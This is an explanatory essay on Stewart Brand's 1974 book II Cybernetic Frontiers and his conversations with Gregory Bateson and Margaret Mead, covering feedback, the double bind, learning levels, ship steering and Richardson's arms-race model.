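# Stewart Brand's II Cybernetic Frontiers and the Conversations with Gregory Bateson

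## What is II Cybernetic Frontiers, and what does it mean by cybernetics?

Stewart Brand's *II Cybernetic Frontiers* (1974) is a short book that combines two magazine articles. One reports Brand's conversations with Gregory Bateson, a British-born anthropologist who had spent about twenty-five years applying cybernetics to psychiatry and the study of animals. The other describes Spacewar, an early computer game, and the programmers who stayed up at night to play it. Cybernetics is the study of communication and control in living things, machines and societies. Brand thought that his two subjects, though seemingly unrelated, both undercut people's faith in deliberate planning. He later recorded another conversation, in which Bateson and his former wife, the American anthropologist Margaret Mead, discussed how cybernetics began. It was published as Brand, Bateson and Mead's *For God's Sake,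 Margaret* (1976).

Brand, born in Illinois in 1938, took a biology degree at Stanford in 1960 and then served two years as an infantry lieutenant. He made his name with the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to books, tools and supplies for people who wanted to build, grow and learn things for themselves. He edited and published it from 1968 to 1971, and it won a National Book Award in 1972. He knew something of cybernetics well before he turned to Bateson's work. Brand writes that he came to it from "biology, world-saving, and mysticism", and that he was looking for a book to connect scientific and religious thinking about whole systems. He did not find one in three years of going through books for the *Catalog*.

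Bateson (1904–1980) was the son of the geneticist William Bateson. He was sent to New Guinea in 1927, at 22, to measure skulls, but ended up studying the Iatmul people of the Sepik River. He met Mead there, married her in 1936, and worked with her in Bali. After the Second World War they both took part in the Macy conferences, where mathematicians, physicists, physiologists, psychiatrists and a few anthropologists met until 1953 to work out what cybernetics was. Harvard dismissed him after he had taught there briefly, and he moved to a psychiatric clinic in California. The research he began there led to the theory that made him famous, the double bind, which holds that a person can go mad in a relationship where they receive contradictory messages, are punished for every response and cannot leave. In the 1960s he studied porpoises in the Virgin Islands and Hawaii. When Brand sought him out,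 he was teaching a course called "The Biology of Culture and Consciousness" at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

### Feedback and runaway

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in a 1948 book. The field's central idea is feedback, in which the result of an action alters the next action.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 16 measures a gap of 4 degrees and turns up the furnace. As the room warms, the gap shrinks and the thermostat turns the furnace down again. If each trip round this loop halves the gap, it goes from 4 degrees to 2, to 1, to a half. If somebody opens a window, the gap reappears and the loop starts closing it again, although nobody designed the thermostat with windows in mind. This is called negative feedback because the correction runs in the opposite direction to the error.

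(Most household thermostats only switch the furnace on and off, so the temperature wobbles around 20 degrees and never settles exactly on it. Bateson liked this feature of self-correcting things. He told Brand that every apparently straight line in a living body is really a corrected line, "a wobble".)

If the wires are crossed, the furnace burns harder as the room gets warmer. The parts are the same as before, but the sign of the feedback has changed, so a room one degree too warm receives extra heat and gets warmer still. If each trip round the loop adds half the gap instead of removing half, the room is 1.5 degrees too warm after one trip, 2.25 after two and, in theory, nearly 58 after ten. In practice, the furnace reaches its limit or the house burns down first. This is positive feedback, or runaway, and it usually stops only when part of the system reaches its limit or fails.

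If *k* is the fraction of the gap by which the system responds on each trip, a starting gap *g* becomes *g*(1 − *k*)ⁿ after *n* trips with negative feedback and *g*(1 + *k*)ⁿ with positive feedback. The negative-feedback formula also shows that a correction in the right direction can be too strong. If the thermostat controls cooling as well as heating and responds by two and a half times the gap, a room 4 degrees too cold becomes 6 degrees too warm, then 9 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing.

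Bateson had studied runaway in human relationships before he encountered it in engineering. In the 1930s he used the word schismogenesis for relationships in which each side's behaviour drives the other's further, as when one group's boasting provokes more boasting from its rival. He was puzzled that the Iatmul had many such rivalries, yet their society had not broken up. According to Brand, after Bateson got to know the early cyberneticians in America, he rewrote the end of *Naven*, his book on the Iatmul, and explained the society's survival by a balance among the opposing tendencies.

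### Machines as the special case

The people who founded cybernetics took many of their examples from weapons. In the 1976 conversation, which Kleiner and Brand reprinted ten years later in *News That Stayed News*, Bateson illustrated self-correction with a missile that measures the angle between its heading and its target and uses that angle to steer. Mead remembered guided missiles as the models that participants in the early meetings had to work with.

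In *II Cybernetic Frontiers*, Brand keeps the standard definition of cybernetics as the science of communication and control, but he treats machines as a "special case" that readers may take up or ignore. For Brand, the science is mainly about life, or in his phrase, "maintaining circuit".

Bateson uses the word "circuit" for the whole loop of influences that joins an organism or a machine to its surroundings. Brand's simplest example works like a thermostat. A chilled body shivers until it is warm, then stops. His other examples are looser: a student teaches the teacher how to teach the student better, flesh becomes ashes and then flesh again, an ice age periodically stresses the system, and a porpoise under observation pesters its observer. Brand preferred "circuit" to "feedback loop" because it suggested a network that an observer could trace in part but never separate from everything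 else.

If any cycle counts as a circuit, the word explains much less than "negative feedback" does. A shivering body corrects an identifiable error, but Brand names nothing that a recurring ice age corrects. He seems to have shared some of this doubt. He writes that he is still getting used to Bateson's usage, and when he asks what the networks are made of, he answers only "influence, I guess". Bateson was not attached to the term either. When Brand asked about it again in December 1973, Bateson said that "circuit" suggested narrow pathways that might hardly be needed to explain how a system lived, and that "field" might be better.

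Brand treats the hierarchy of levels as the second main topic of cybernetics, alongside the circuit. A message can be about another message, as when a speaker uses tone of voice to show whether the words are meant as a joke or a threat. Much of what Bateson said about madness, play and learning depends on what happens when two levels contradict each other.

Information travels round a circuit. In the preface, Brand describes it as a difference that has no weight or energy of its own but still makes things happen. His best illustration, which comes from Bateson, is that you may write an angry reply to a letter you never received. The letter's absence is enough to make you act. A thermostat works in a similar way, since it is set off by a difference between two temperatures, which is not itself an object in the room. Brand took the point seriously enough to dedicate the book "to the difference".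 He also admitted that nobody yet had a theory that formally linked information to matter and energy.

Wiener's book had already applied cybernetics to animals as well as machines. Brand departed from Wiener by ranking living things above machines. His book must have seemed odd to readers in 1974 who associated cybernetics with computers and automation, because it opened by dismissing machines and then devoted half its length to a computer laboratory.

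### The book and its preface

Random House and The Bookworks, a small Berkeley publisher, released the book together. The first printing, in February 1974, consisted of 20,000 paperbacks, priced at two dollars, and 1,500 clothbound copies.

The Bateson piece, "Both Sides of the Necessary Paradox", comes first. *Harper's* had printed a shorter version in November 1973. Brand took a tape recorder to two meetings of Bateson's class and then to Bateson's half-finished house on the coast at Big Sur, and he kept going back. He admits the article was partly an excuse to spend time with Bateson, whom many other admirers were also pestering. The article wanders, with interruptions from Bateson's five-year-old daughter and a break for tea, and Brand says he came away with too much material for tidy reporting.

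"Fanatic Life and Symbolic Death Among the Computer Bums" follows. *Rolling Stone* had printed it, also somewhat condensed, in December 1972, with photographs by Annie Leibovitz. It begins with a Spacewar tournament at Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, then covers the people and institutions behind the game. Two appendices explain how to get access to a computer and how to put together your own Spacewar. Each article has an epilog dated December 1973, in which Brand describes what had changed in the intervening year. The book closes with "Softwar", a proposal for making warfare refereed and kept within set bounds, much like sport.

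Brand tells the reader in the preface that he considers the Spacewar piece the better of the two. It was "more easily informative", and its subject would directly affect more people as small computers found their way into homes and pockets. He calls the Bateson piece awkward. He put it first all the same, because he was convinced that what Bateson was getting at would indirectly affect nearly everybody. So the order reflects a bet about which ideas reach furthest, and owes nothing to which article reads better. (Nor did it follow the money. *Rolling Stone* paid him $800, while *Harper's* paid $1,000, which he split evenly with Bateson.)

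The preface also makes the claim that is meant to hold the book together. Brand writes that the two frontiers are "polar opposites in their relation to computing machines", but that both "subvert" the "conscious purposefulness" of which human beings are especially proud. Conscious purpose, as Bateson used the term, is the deliberate pursuit of a goal by someone who sees only part of the circuit that the pursuit disturbs. Bateson's half of the book clearly fits the claim, since the shortcomings of purpose are his constant theme. The computer half is harder to fit in. At the end of the first epilog, just before he turns to Spacewar, Brand calls computer science "the sovereign domain of rational purpose" and remarks that machines do only what people tell them. If both statements are true, the subversion has to come from the people at the keyboards, who were using expensive equipment for something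 that nobody in charge had planned. Brand does not settle in the preface whether that is the same kind of subversion as Bateson's.

### The magazine and the order of events

In the first epilog Brand invited readers to write to a new magazine, where he meant to print papers, letters and gossip on what he called "organic cybernetics". The magazine was *CoEvolution Quarterly*, whose first issue is dated 22 March 1974. POINT, the foundation that gave away the proceeds of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, published it. The biologists Paul Ehrlich, who had taught Brand at Stanford, and Peter Raven had introduced the word "coevolution" in 1965 for how plants and the caterpillars that eat them evolve in response to each other. In the example that opens the first issue, milkweeds evolved a poison, monarch caterpillars evolved a tolerance for it, and the adult butterflies, full of the poison, became disgusting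 to birds. Another butterfly, the viceroy, came to look like the monarch and gained the same protection, while the milkweeds began to vary their poisons from plant to plant. On this view, these changes were the evolution of a relationship between species.

The magazine ran for 43 issues over ten years without advertising and was openly influenced by Bateson. In the anthology by Kleiner and Brand, Brand recalls that Bateson taught him to stop obsessing over things and attend to the relations between them. Attending to those relations became one of the magazine's tasks. The conversation with Mead filled pages 32 to 44 of the tenth issue.

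Any judgement about how much Brand took from Bateson depends on the order of events. Brand gives the dates up to February 1974 in the book, and the later ones come from the magazine and its anthology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960 | Brand briefly meets Bateson at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California |
| Autumn 1971 | Brand writes the position paper from which he later takes "Softwar" |
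| Summer 1972 | Brand reads Bateson's collected essays, *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* |
| October 1972 | Brand watches the Spacewar tournament at Stanford |
| About December 1972 | Brand interviews Bateson for the first time; *Rolling Stone* prints the Spacewar article |
| November 1973 | *Harper's* prints the Bateson article |
| December 1973 | Brand visits Bateson again and writes the two epilogs |
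| February 1974 | *II Cybernetic Frontiers* appears |
| March 1974 | *CoEvolution Quarterly* begins |
| 1976 | Brand records Bateson and Mead at Bateson's home near Santa Cruz; the magazine prints the conversation in June |

The book reverses the order in which Brand did the work. He went to the Spacewar tournament before he interviewed Bateson, but a few months after reading Bateson's *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), which he says began to supply a connection he had been missing. Bateson could therefore have shaped the original Spacewar reporting through his essays, but hardly through the interviews. The book's version is slightly less secure evidence on this point, because it is longer than the magazine version and Brand made at least one change, disguising the name of a corporate research centre whose head office had complained. Brand wrote "Softwar" the year before he read Bateson's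 essays, so they could not have influenced it.

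## Why did Bateson tell Brand that wanting control is a pathology?

Bateson was answering a question about madness. Brand had asked him what drives the double bind and suggested control. Bateson sighed and agreed up to a point. "To want control is the pathology," he said, because nobody ever gets it. His reasons appear elsewhere in the conversation and in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. He thought that anyone who tries to control a living system is part of it, sees only a little of it, and cannot act on it without being affected in return.

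### Why purpose sees so little

A wood was one of Bateson's favourite examples of a living system. In *Steps*, he points out that every species in a wood can produce more young than it needs to replace itself, and that competition and mutual dependence hold the numbers down. If somebody kills the thrushes, other populations may grow exponentially until something else stops them. If hunger stops them, the survivors end up half starved and have overgrazed their food. He thought bodies and societies kept their balance in the same precarious way.

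Nobody who interferes with such a system can be aware of all of it, or even of everything in their own mind. Bateson compares consciousness to a television screen. The screen would need extra circuitry to show what was happening inside the set, and still more to show what was happening in that circuitry. Consciousness therefore has to select, and Bateson believed that it mostly selects what bears on a purpose. Someone who wants D notices that B leads to C and C leads to D, and therefore does B. Those steps may be correct, but the plan leaves out whatever else B affects and how D acts back on B. In a sentence that Brand quoted in his article, Bateson wrote that life depends on "interlocking circuits of contingency", of which consciousness sees only "short arcs".

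Bateson's fullest example was the insecticide DDT. People used it to protect crops and keep soldiers from catching malaria, and it worked. But insects became resistant, the animals that ate them died, the human population grew, and manufacturers acquired a large stake in DDT's continued use. Scientists knew by 1950 that DDT poisoned many other animals, yet serious restrictions were only beginning in 1970. Bateson wrote that the world had become addicted. He granted that people had always had purposes, but he worried that they now had the machinery to carry them out on this scale.

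Bateson's case against control itself starts from the governor of a steam engine, the device that cuts the fuel when the engine runs too fast. The engine's speed sets the governor's position, and that speed depends partly on what the governor did a moment before, so the governor is not simply in charge, even though it looks that way. Bateson applied the same reasoning to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who needed informers to tell him how Germans were responding to his propaganda and then had to adjust it to suit what he heard.

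This argument supports only part of what Bateson told Brand. Governors do hold engines at a steady speed, and a science of control could hardly exist if control never happened. Bateson rules out *unilateral* control, in which one part acts on the rest and the rest does not act on it. But influence can run both ways and still be very unequal. Goebbels had to listen to ordinary Germans, but he could have them arrested and they could not arrest him. Bateson half admits this when he says that the myth of power is "self-validating" to the extent that everybody believes it. He was more interested in what the belief does to people, and wrote that it is "the idea of power" that corrupts.

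### The double bind

Brand illustrates the double bind with a couple. One says "Tell me you love me", the other does, and the first asks why the other says it only when asked. At one level this is a request for a declaration of love, but at another the declaration is worth having only if it comes unprompted, which the request has already made impossible. Bateson then described a subtler version in which nobody complains. The person who asked accepts the affection, but it still means nothing, just as a porpoise's smile means nothing because a porpoise cannot change its face.

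So far this is only an irritating conversation. There is no serious threat, and either person can leave. Bateson and his colleagues set further conditions in the 1956 paper that introduced the theory (reprinted in *Steps*). The pattern has to recur until the victim expects it. One of the conflicting orders is more abstract than the other and often comes through gesture or tone of voice, and the victim cannot point out the contradiction. After enough of this, almost any part of the sequence can set off panic or rage.

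Bateson took the idea of levels from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types, which forbids a class from being a member of itself and rules out sentences like "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. A logician can discard such a sentence, but a creature living in time has to carry on with the contradiction. Bateson notes that even a computer led into a paradox by bad programming oscillates rather than vanishing.

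A person who demands love is trying to control something that loses its value when it is commanded. Brand asked how innocent the victim was. "Not innocent at all," said Bateson, and he quoted a schizophrenic patient: "If it's not the way I want it, I'll prove it!" The patient was fighting with "this same tool" and could not let go of it. On this view, both people are trying to control the relationship. This fits the rest of Bateson's thinking, but it is hard on the patient, who in the 1956 version was typically a child who could not escape.

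The double bind theory has not lasted as an explanation of schizophrenia. Bateson and his colleagues acknowledged in their 1956 paper that nobody had statistically tested their picture of the family, and later researchers found the double bind hard to define and measure. Twin and adoption studies point to a large inherited component in the illness. NeuRA's *Family relationships* (2022), a summary of published reviews, reports moderate-quality evidence that parents of people with schizophrenia communicate much less clearly than other parents. But unclear communication is not the same as a double bind, and the comparison cannot show whether the unclear communication contributed to the illness, resulted from living with it, or has the same genetic source. The theory did more to stimulate treatment. Gibney's *The Double Bind Theory* (2006) reports that several members of Bateson's research group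 went on to form the first schools of family therapy.

### The South Downs

When Brand asked for a definition of pathology, Bateson answered in terms of ecology. A forest or tide pool that is doing well slowly becomes more complex, up to the limit that its space and oxygen allow. Ecologists called the state it reaches climax, and Bateson defined pathology as whatever destroyed that state.

Bateson's example was the South Downs, the chalk hills in southern England where he had collected beetles and flowers at the age of 12. Sheep and rabbits kept the turf about an inch high, and 30 or 40 species of plants grew in it. When cars arrived, the sheep kept getting onto the roads, and they were removed because fencing the hills cost too much. The rabbits kept the grass down fairly well for some years, until people decided to exterminate them with a virus, as the Australians had done. When Bateson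 went back in the late 1960s, the grass was three feet high and consisted of about five of the old species, plus a few invaders. Drivers had wanted clear roads and farmers had wanted fewer rabbits, and in getting both they destroyed most of the flowers without meaning to.

Brand concludes that health is complexity and that disease reduces complexity to monotony. The hills had lost variety, but his further claim that a weedy system contains less biomass hardly follows from this case, since grass three feet high almost certainly holds more plant matter than turf an inch high.

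The Downs also fit Bateson's own definition badly, because short chalk turf is not a climax. Without grazing it gives way to tall grass, then scrub, and in time woodland, so the orchids of his boyhood depended on farmers who kept sheep for the butcher, whom Bateson himself mentions. Human purposes had kept the turf rich before different ones ruined it. Bateson is more convincing about speed. He stressed the word "sudden", arguing that abrupt changes spare only the most flexible species, the ones we call weeds. That is a good argument against making fast changes for a single reason, but many purposeful changes are slow and made for several reasons.

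### A porpoise and a laboratory animal

Bateson thought contradiction could teach as well as harm, and he explained how by sorting learning into levels. At level zero an animal gives a fixed response. At level one it corrects its response, as Pavlov's dogs did when they learned to salivate at a bell. At level two, which he called deutero-learning, it learns what kind of situation it is in, and therefore what kinds of response are worth trying. He thought mostly mystics reached a third level, at which people revise the habits they formed at level two.

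His best evidence for level two came from a female porpoise whose trainer was to reward her with a fish only when she did something new. In each of the first fourteen sessions she mostly repeated whatever had earned a fish the time before, then did something different more or less by accident. Before the fifteenth session she became very excited in the holding tank, and when she came out, Bateson told Brand, she did twelve new things one after another. She had grasped that the trainer was rewarding novelty.

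In *Steps*, Bateson instead counts eight conspicuous acts in the fifteenth session, four of them entirely new. The written figure is safer because he cites the trainers' own report of a carefully recorded experiment, but either number supports the conclusion. He also didn't tell Brand that being in the wrong upset the porpoise so much that the trainer broke the rules many times, giving her fish she had not earned to save their relationship. Bateson told Brand that "the pressure of contradiction" had made her jump a level. The fuller account suggests that she also needed a trainer who was willing to relieve that pressure.

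Bateson contrasted the porpoise with animals that break down in the laboratory. An experimenter trains an animal to tell a circle from an ellipse, then makes the ellipse rounder and the circle flatter until the animal can no longer tell them apart. By then it has learned to take the harness and the smell of the room as signs that it must discriminate, when the only sensible thing to do is guess. An untrained animal faced with the same random choice shows no distress. Bateson said that a wild animal that eats beetles doesn't go mad either when nine stones out of ten have no beetle under them. He classed the laboratory breakdown as a double bind. The porpoise's old rule had also stopped working, but she could discover a better one and earn a fish for it, while the laboratory animal could only guess in a place where its training gave it every reason to think guessing was wrong.

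### Game theory and thinking computers

Bateson's objection to game theory follows from this scheme. Game theory is the mathematics of choosing the best move when the result also depends on what other people choose. Bateson argued that the ideal player in John von Neumann's version never gets beyond level zero because it calculates perfectly. The player may change tactics but cannot change its idea of what game it is in. Bateson told Brand that most applications of the theory tended to "perpetuate the rules of the game" as the players currently saw them.

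Bateson had foreign policy in mind. In *Steps*, he describes governments that feed the apparent rules of international rivalry into computers and ask for the move least likely to lose. A government that follows the advice confirms those rules, its rivals do the same with their own computers, and the rules become more rigid. The danger is real, but calculation can also show that every available move ends badly, which gives governments a strong reason to negotiate different rules.

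In "Pathologies of Epistemology", a talk from 1969, Bateson said that "the man plus the computer plus the environment" thinks, and that the computer alone does not. This follows from his unusual idea of mind. He counted as mental any system that responds to differences, passes them round closed loops, supplies its own energy for many of its responses, and corrects itself by trial and error. He therefore counted a redwood forest as a mental system. A man felling a tree adjusts each stroke to the cut left by the last one, so for Bateson the mental process runs through the tree, the eyes, the brain, the muscles and the axe.

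In another essay in the book, "The Cybernetics of 'Self'", he called the computer only one arc of a larger circuit, which always includes a person and their surroundings. He disliked the engineers' terms "input" and "output" because they cut the computer off from the rest of the circuit. He allowed one exception: a computer that senses its own temperature and adjusts a fan is doing a little simple thinking about its temperature. The woodcutter's brain is also only an arc of a larger circuit, so he was not ranking brains above machines. By his criteria, a machine that sensed the results of its own actions in the world and corrected them could complete a circuit with no person in it, though he did not discuss that case.

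### Two critics

Bateson sometimes moved carelessly from one kind of fact to another. He told Brand that the most ancient difference between the sexes was probably the one between a single egg and a million sperm, and that men therefore want to squander while women would like a unique man. Pam Hart, a programmer who had helped start a community computing project in San Francisco, heard this passage from a friend who believed that Bateson had "got the truth". She called it "garbage information". In her objection, which Brand printed in the second epilog, she rejected assumptions about men and women based on how a child is born, arguing that many of the differences were cultural and had to do especially with economics.

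Bateson's text partly answers Hart. Bateson thought people should live with the tension between monogamy and its opposite, and he recommended neither. But this defends his advice, not the premise Hart had attacked. He offers no evidence for the step from reproductive cells to what people want. His own theory of levels should have made him wary of that step, because he repeatedly warns against applying a description of one level to another.

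Ricky James Roberson had a broader complaint in a review of Brand's book for *Creative Computing* magazine. Roberson enjoyed the Spacewar half, but thought that in the other half Brand and Bateson presented "unsupported personal hypotheses" as undeniable facts. Roberson also objected to Bateson's bias against experiments and to both men's belief in mysticism and LSD. Roberson misjudged Bateson on LSD. In *Steps*, Bateson writes that he is not sure the drug leads to wisdom, and that pure dream, like pure purpose, struck him as "rather trivial".

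Bateson was biased against experiments, but he also had an argument for distrusting them. If subjects can tell from the laboratory what sort of situation they are in, their behaviour may mostly reflect the laboratory setting. That is a reason to distrust some experiments, but a boyhood memory and a later visit are still no substitute for a survey of the South Downs. Bateson complained to Brand that his students never held a theory tightly enough for the data to have any impact on it. The porpoise study meets that standard, since the porpoise might never have caught on. It is much harder to say what observation would count against the idea that health is complexity.

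### Looking for a cure

Brand had come to ask for a way out. If purposive action is the disease, looking for a cure seems to be more of the same, and Bateson saw this problem at once. He said that merely asking what to do about it "chops the total ecology". He told Brand that he was really talking about Taoism, the Chinese tradition of following the natural Way, and that anyone who wants a cure for a breach of Taoism is asking for another breach. He offered no solution to colonial rule either. He said that making the natives resemble the colonists was tyranny, and that insisting they never change was just as deadly. When Brand asked how a relationship could work without preferences, Bateson allowed only a preference for its complexity, though acting on that preference is also purposive.

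Bateson saw Alcoholics Anonymous as a working example of a way out of wanting control. In his account, the sober alcoholic treats the bottle as an opponent and takes pride in resisting it. Success removes the challenge, so he shows his strength by risking one drink, and goes on a binge. Friends who urge him to be strong feed the pride that defeats him. The organisation's first step is to admit that he is powerless over alcohol, which ends the contest and lets him see himself as part of something larger. Bateson did not claim that this described every alcoholic. He also noted that the organisation has a single purpose, to carry its message to alcoholics who want it, and is in that respect "no more sophisticated than General Motors". He excused this because its aim was service rather than dominance. Brand wanted to ask what the equivalent would be for a whole civilisation, but they never got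 to it.

In *Steps*, Bateson recommends humility, love, art, religion and contact with animals, most of which engage more of a person than conscious planning does. He was also willing to try legislation, and in March 1970 he wrote testimony to a Hawaii state senate committee supporting a bill to set up an environmental office and a university research centre. The bill passed. He wanted the office and centre to study the causes of environmental damage instead of treating one symptom after another. This was still purposive action, but it took into account more of the circuit of causes and effects.

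The same testimony describes it as "reasonably certain" that DDT had doomed all fish-eating birds, but ospreys, brown pelicans and bald eagles recovered across much of North America after governments restricted the chemical. People had noticed a harm that the original plan left out and had set about correcting it on purpose.

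## What did Bateson and Margaret Mead add in 1976?

In March 1976 Brand took a tape recorder to Bateson's home near Santa Cruz, and this time Margaret Mead was there too. Mead had been famous since *Coming of Age in Samoa* came out in 1928 and was now the best-known anthropologist in America. She and Bateson were both in their seventies and met "seldom though always affectionately", as Brand wrote when he introduced *For God's Sake, Margaret* in the magazine that summer.

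In the earlier interviews, Bateson had mostly explained why attempts at control fail. With Mead there to prompt and contradict him, he talked more about how control works, using a ship and an arms race as examples. They also quarrelled about cameras, which raised the question of where an observer stands.

### The Macy conferences and the problem of purpose

Brand began by asking how the Macy conferences had started. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for ten of them between 1946 and 1953, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them. Mead remembered him as an autocrat who invited people and then kept them from talking. He told the physiologist Ralph Gerard, "You can talk next year."

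Mead and Bateson had hoped the meetings would produce a language all the sciences could share, but Mead said they never got very far. The anthropologists wanted Wiener and his colleagues to look at patterns, but the mathematicians kept asking for longer runs of numbers. The psychologist Kurt Lewin misunderstood even the word "feedback", taking it to mean telling a group afterwards how it had done, which is roughly what it means in offices today.

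Bateson's excitement had begun earlier, at a 1942 meeting that was officially about "cerebral inhibition" but really about hypnosis. He said most of the talk about feedback was over lunch. Mead replied that she had sat somewhere else at lunch and had heard it at the conference itself. They were recalling events from 34 years earlier, so such details deserve some caution. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which Mead called the first great paper on cybernetics.

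Bateson called the new idea "a solution to the problem of purpose". Aristotle had counted the end a thing aims at among its causes, and philosophers called it the final cause. But it is hard to see how an end that lies in the future can cause what happens now. Many scientists therefore refused to explain anything by its purpose, and Bateson had written *Naven* under that rule.

A target-seeking torpedo offers a way round the difficulty. Like Bateson's missile, it steers by its error, which exists in the present, so nothing in the future has to cause its behaviour. Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, a commentary on the 1943 paper, quotes the paper's claim that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The 1943 paper contrasts the torpedo with a clock, which runs in an orderly way but towards no final state. It also describes a cat that runs towards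 where the mouse is going to be.

Feedback explains how a thing can pursue a goal, but not where the goal comes from. A navy chooses the torpedo's target, and a householder sets the thermostat. Feedback also doesn't explain well how someone can pursue a goal that isn't there. A person searching the house for keys left at the office is acting with a purpose, but gets no signals from the keys.

Mead took a more practical lesson from the meetings. She thought people had attributed too much to babies' temperaments, as if a mother simply responded to a quiet or restless child. Cybernetics led her to see a loop in which what the child had already learned became the stimulus for what the mother did next.

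### The box and the circuit

Bateson complained that cyberneticians "in the narrow sense of the word" had gone off into "input-output". Brand suggested he meant computer science, and Bateson agreed. He had made the same complaint to Brand in 1973, but this time he illustrated it on a piece of yellow paper. In an engineer's circuit, a sense organ reports an event, the report affects something further along, and the effects return to the start. The engineer cuts this loop in two places, calls one cut the input and the other the output, and studies the box in between.

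Bateson said that Wiener's science was about the whole loop, "and you are part of the bigger circuit". Brand summed this up by saying that the engineer is outside the box and Wiener is inside it. Bateson replied, "I'm inside the box," and Mead said the same. In the drawing that Kleiner and Brand reprinted, the box is labeled "Engineer", and the names of Wiener, Bateson and Mead appear with the larger loop.

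Bateson claimed here that an investigator should draw the boundary widely enough to include whatever acts back on the thing under study. He also made the separate claim that the investigator is inside that boundary. Somebody can accept the first claim without the second. For example, an astronomer can treat a planet and its moons as one system without affecting them. But an anthropologist living in a village can't ignore the second claim, because the villagers respond to the visitor.

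Bateson was also too generous to Wiener and too hard on engineers. In the 1943 paper, Wiener and his co-authors studied behaviour by working back from a system's output to its input. As Gaian Systems notes, Wiener later defined a "black box" as a device with input and output terminals whose inner structure may be unknown. Engineers who design a governor have to study the engine and the governor together. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out the mathematics in 1868 because, as Bateson told Brand, governed engines "would go into oscillation". Bateson's complaint fits those engineers much less well than it fits a programmer who writes a routine to turn one list of numbers into another.

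Later readers have taken the passage as a statement of second-order cybernetics, the physicist Heinz von Foerster's name for a cybernetics that includes the observer in the system observed. Nobody used the term that afternoon, but Mead had a good claim to the idea. She recalled proposing that the Society for General Systems Research apply systems theory to its own organisation. She also recalled the cybernetician Ross Ashby asking, in a light, playful voice, whether she meant that they should apply their principles to themselves. She did, and in 1968 she published a talk on the subject titled "Cybernetics of Cybernetics".

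### Steering a ship

Bateson explained control most clearly with the example of an automatic steering machine on a ship heading east across the Atlantic. The machine compares the ship's heading with east and moves the rudder according to the error. If the ship points north of east, the rudder turns it southward. When the ship points due east, the error is zero and the rudder is straight, but the ship's momentum keeps it turning past east. The machine then corrects the opposite error and overshoots again, so the ship yaws all the way across the ocean, a pattern engineers call hunting.

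Bateson's remedy was a second machine on top of the first, to measure how fast the ship is correcting its error. The faster the error is shrinking, the more the second machine holds back the correction. If *e* is the angle north of east and *u* is the turning push from the rudder, the two machines together give

*u* = −*pe* − *q*(d*e*/d*t*)

where *p* sets how strongly the rudder responds to the error and *q* how strongly it responds to the error's rate of change. While the error is shrinking, d*e*/d*t* is negative, so the second term works against the first.

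Suppose the push directly sets the ship's turning acceleration, the water exerts no drag, and the ship starts 10 degrees north of east. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, it swings forever between 10 degrees north and 10 degrees south. With *q* = 2, it is 7.4 degrees off after one unit of time, 4.1 after two and 0.4 after five, and it never crosses east. The rudder switches sides after the first unit of time, when most of the error remains. Bateson pointed out that anyone who has steered a small boat learns to switch the rudder early like this.

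Bateson called this "feed forward", a term engineers now usually reserve for acting on a disturbance before it causes an error. He also agreed with Brand that the second machine treats the first as something that needs correcting, and he saw this as a hierarchy of logical types. The formula doesn't require that description, because one device can measure both quantities and add them. The remedy didn't depend on cybernetics either, since the engineer Nicolas Minorsky had published an analysis of this kind of steering in 1922.

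### Arms races and petrol taxes

The Iatmul rivalries had left Bateson wondering why such systems did not "blow their tops". The best mathematics he had found for this question came from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who refused to bear arms in the First World War and drove an ambulance instead. Between calls, Richardson sat in the trenches and worked on the mathematics of arms races. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett contemptuously threw Richardson's 1939 monograph across the room to Bateson, who kept it.

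Richardson supposed that each country arms faster the more its rival has. With *x* and *y* as the two countries' armaments, his equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other. The terms with *a* and *b* represent what Richardson called fatigue, the burden of armaments on the country paying for them. *g* and *h* represent standing grievances that would make each side arm even against an unarmed rival. Bateson described the reactions and the fatigue in words but left out the grievances.

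Suppose both countries start with no armaments and *g* = *h* = 1. If *k* = *l* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 2, armaments level off at *x* = *y* = 1, where *y* − 2*x* + 1 and *x* − 2*y* + 1 are both zero. If *k* = *l* = 2 and *a* = *b* = 1, reaction outweighs fatigue and each side's armaments grow without limit as e*ᵗ* − 1.

| Time | Each side's arms when fatigue is stronger | Each side's arms when reaction is stronger |
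|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 147.4 |

In general, the race settles if *ab* is greater than *kl* and runs away if it is smaller. The grievances affect where it settles but not whether it does, so two countries can provoke each other constantly and still reach a steady state.

Bateson recognised this as what he called symmetrical schismogenesis, where each side responds to the other in kind. In an appendix, Richardson had each nation respond to how far the other was ahead. Bateson wrote to ask about the opposite case, a nation "stimulated to aggression by the weakness of the other side". This was closer to what Bateson called complementary schismogenesis, as between a bully and a victim. Richardson did the algebra and reported that it was very unpromising.

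A simplified model shows why. If each side arms in proportion to how far it is behind, and disarms in proportion to how far it is ahead, the gap between them shrinks. If instead the stronger side arms and the weaker side disarms, the gap grows faster as it widens.

In *Naven* Bateson had already proposed that the two forms cancel each other. He told Brand that if bosses and workers have drifted too far apart, you put them all on a cricket field, where they compete as equals and it doesn't matter who wins. If a married couple are locked in a quarrel and one of them sprains an ankle, the other has to help, and they both feel better. These observations are shrewd, but the sprained ankle is luck, not negative feedback. In negative feedback, the worsening quarrel would itself bring on the remedy, as a drop in temperature turns up a furnace. A village that holds a cricket match whenever tempers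 rise would be an example.

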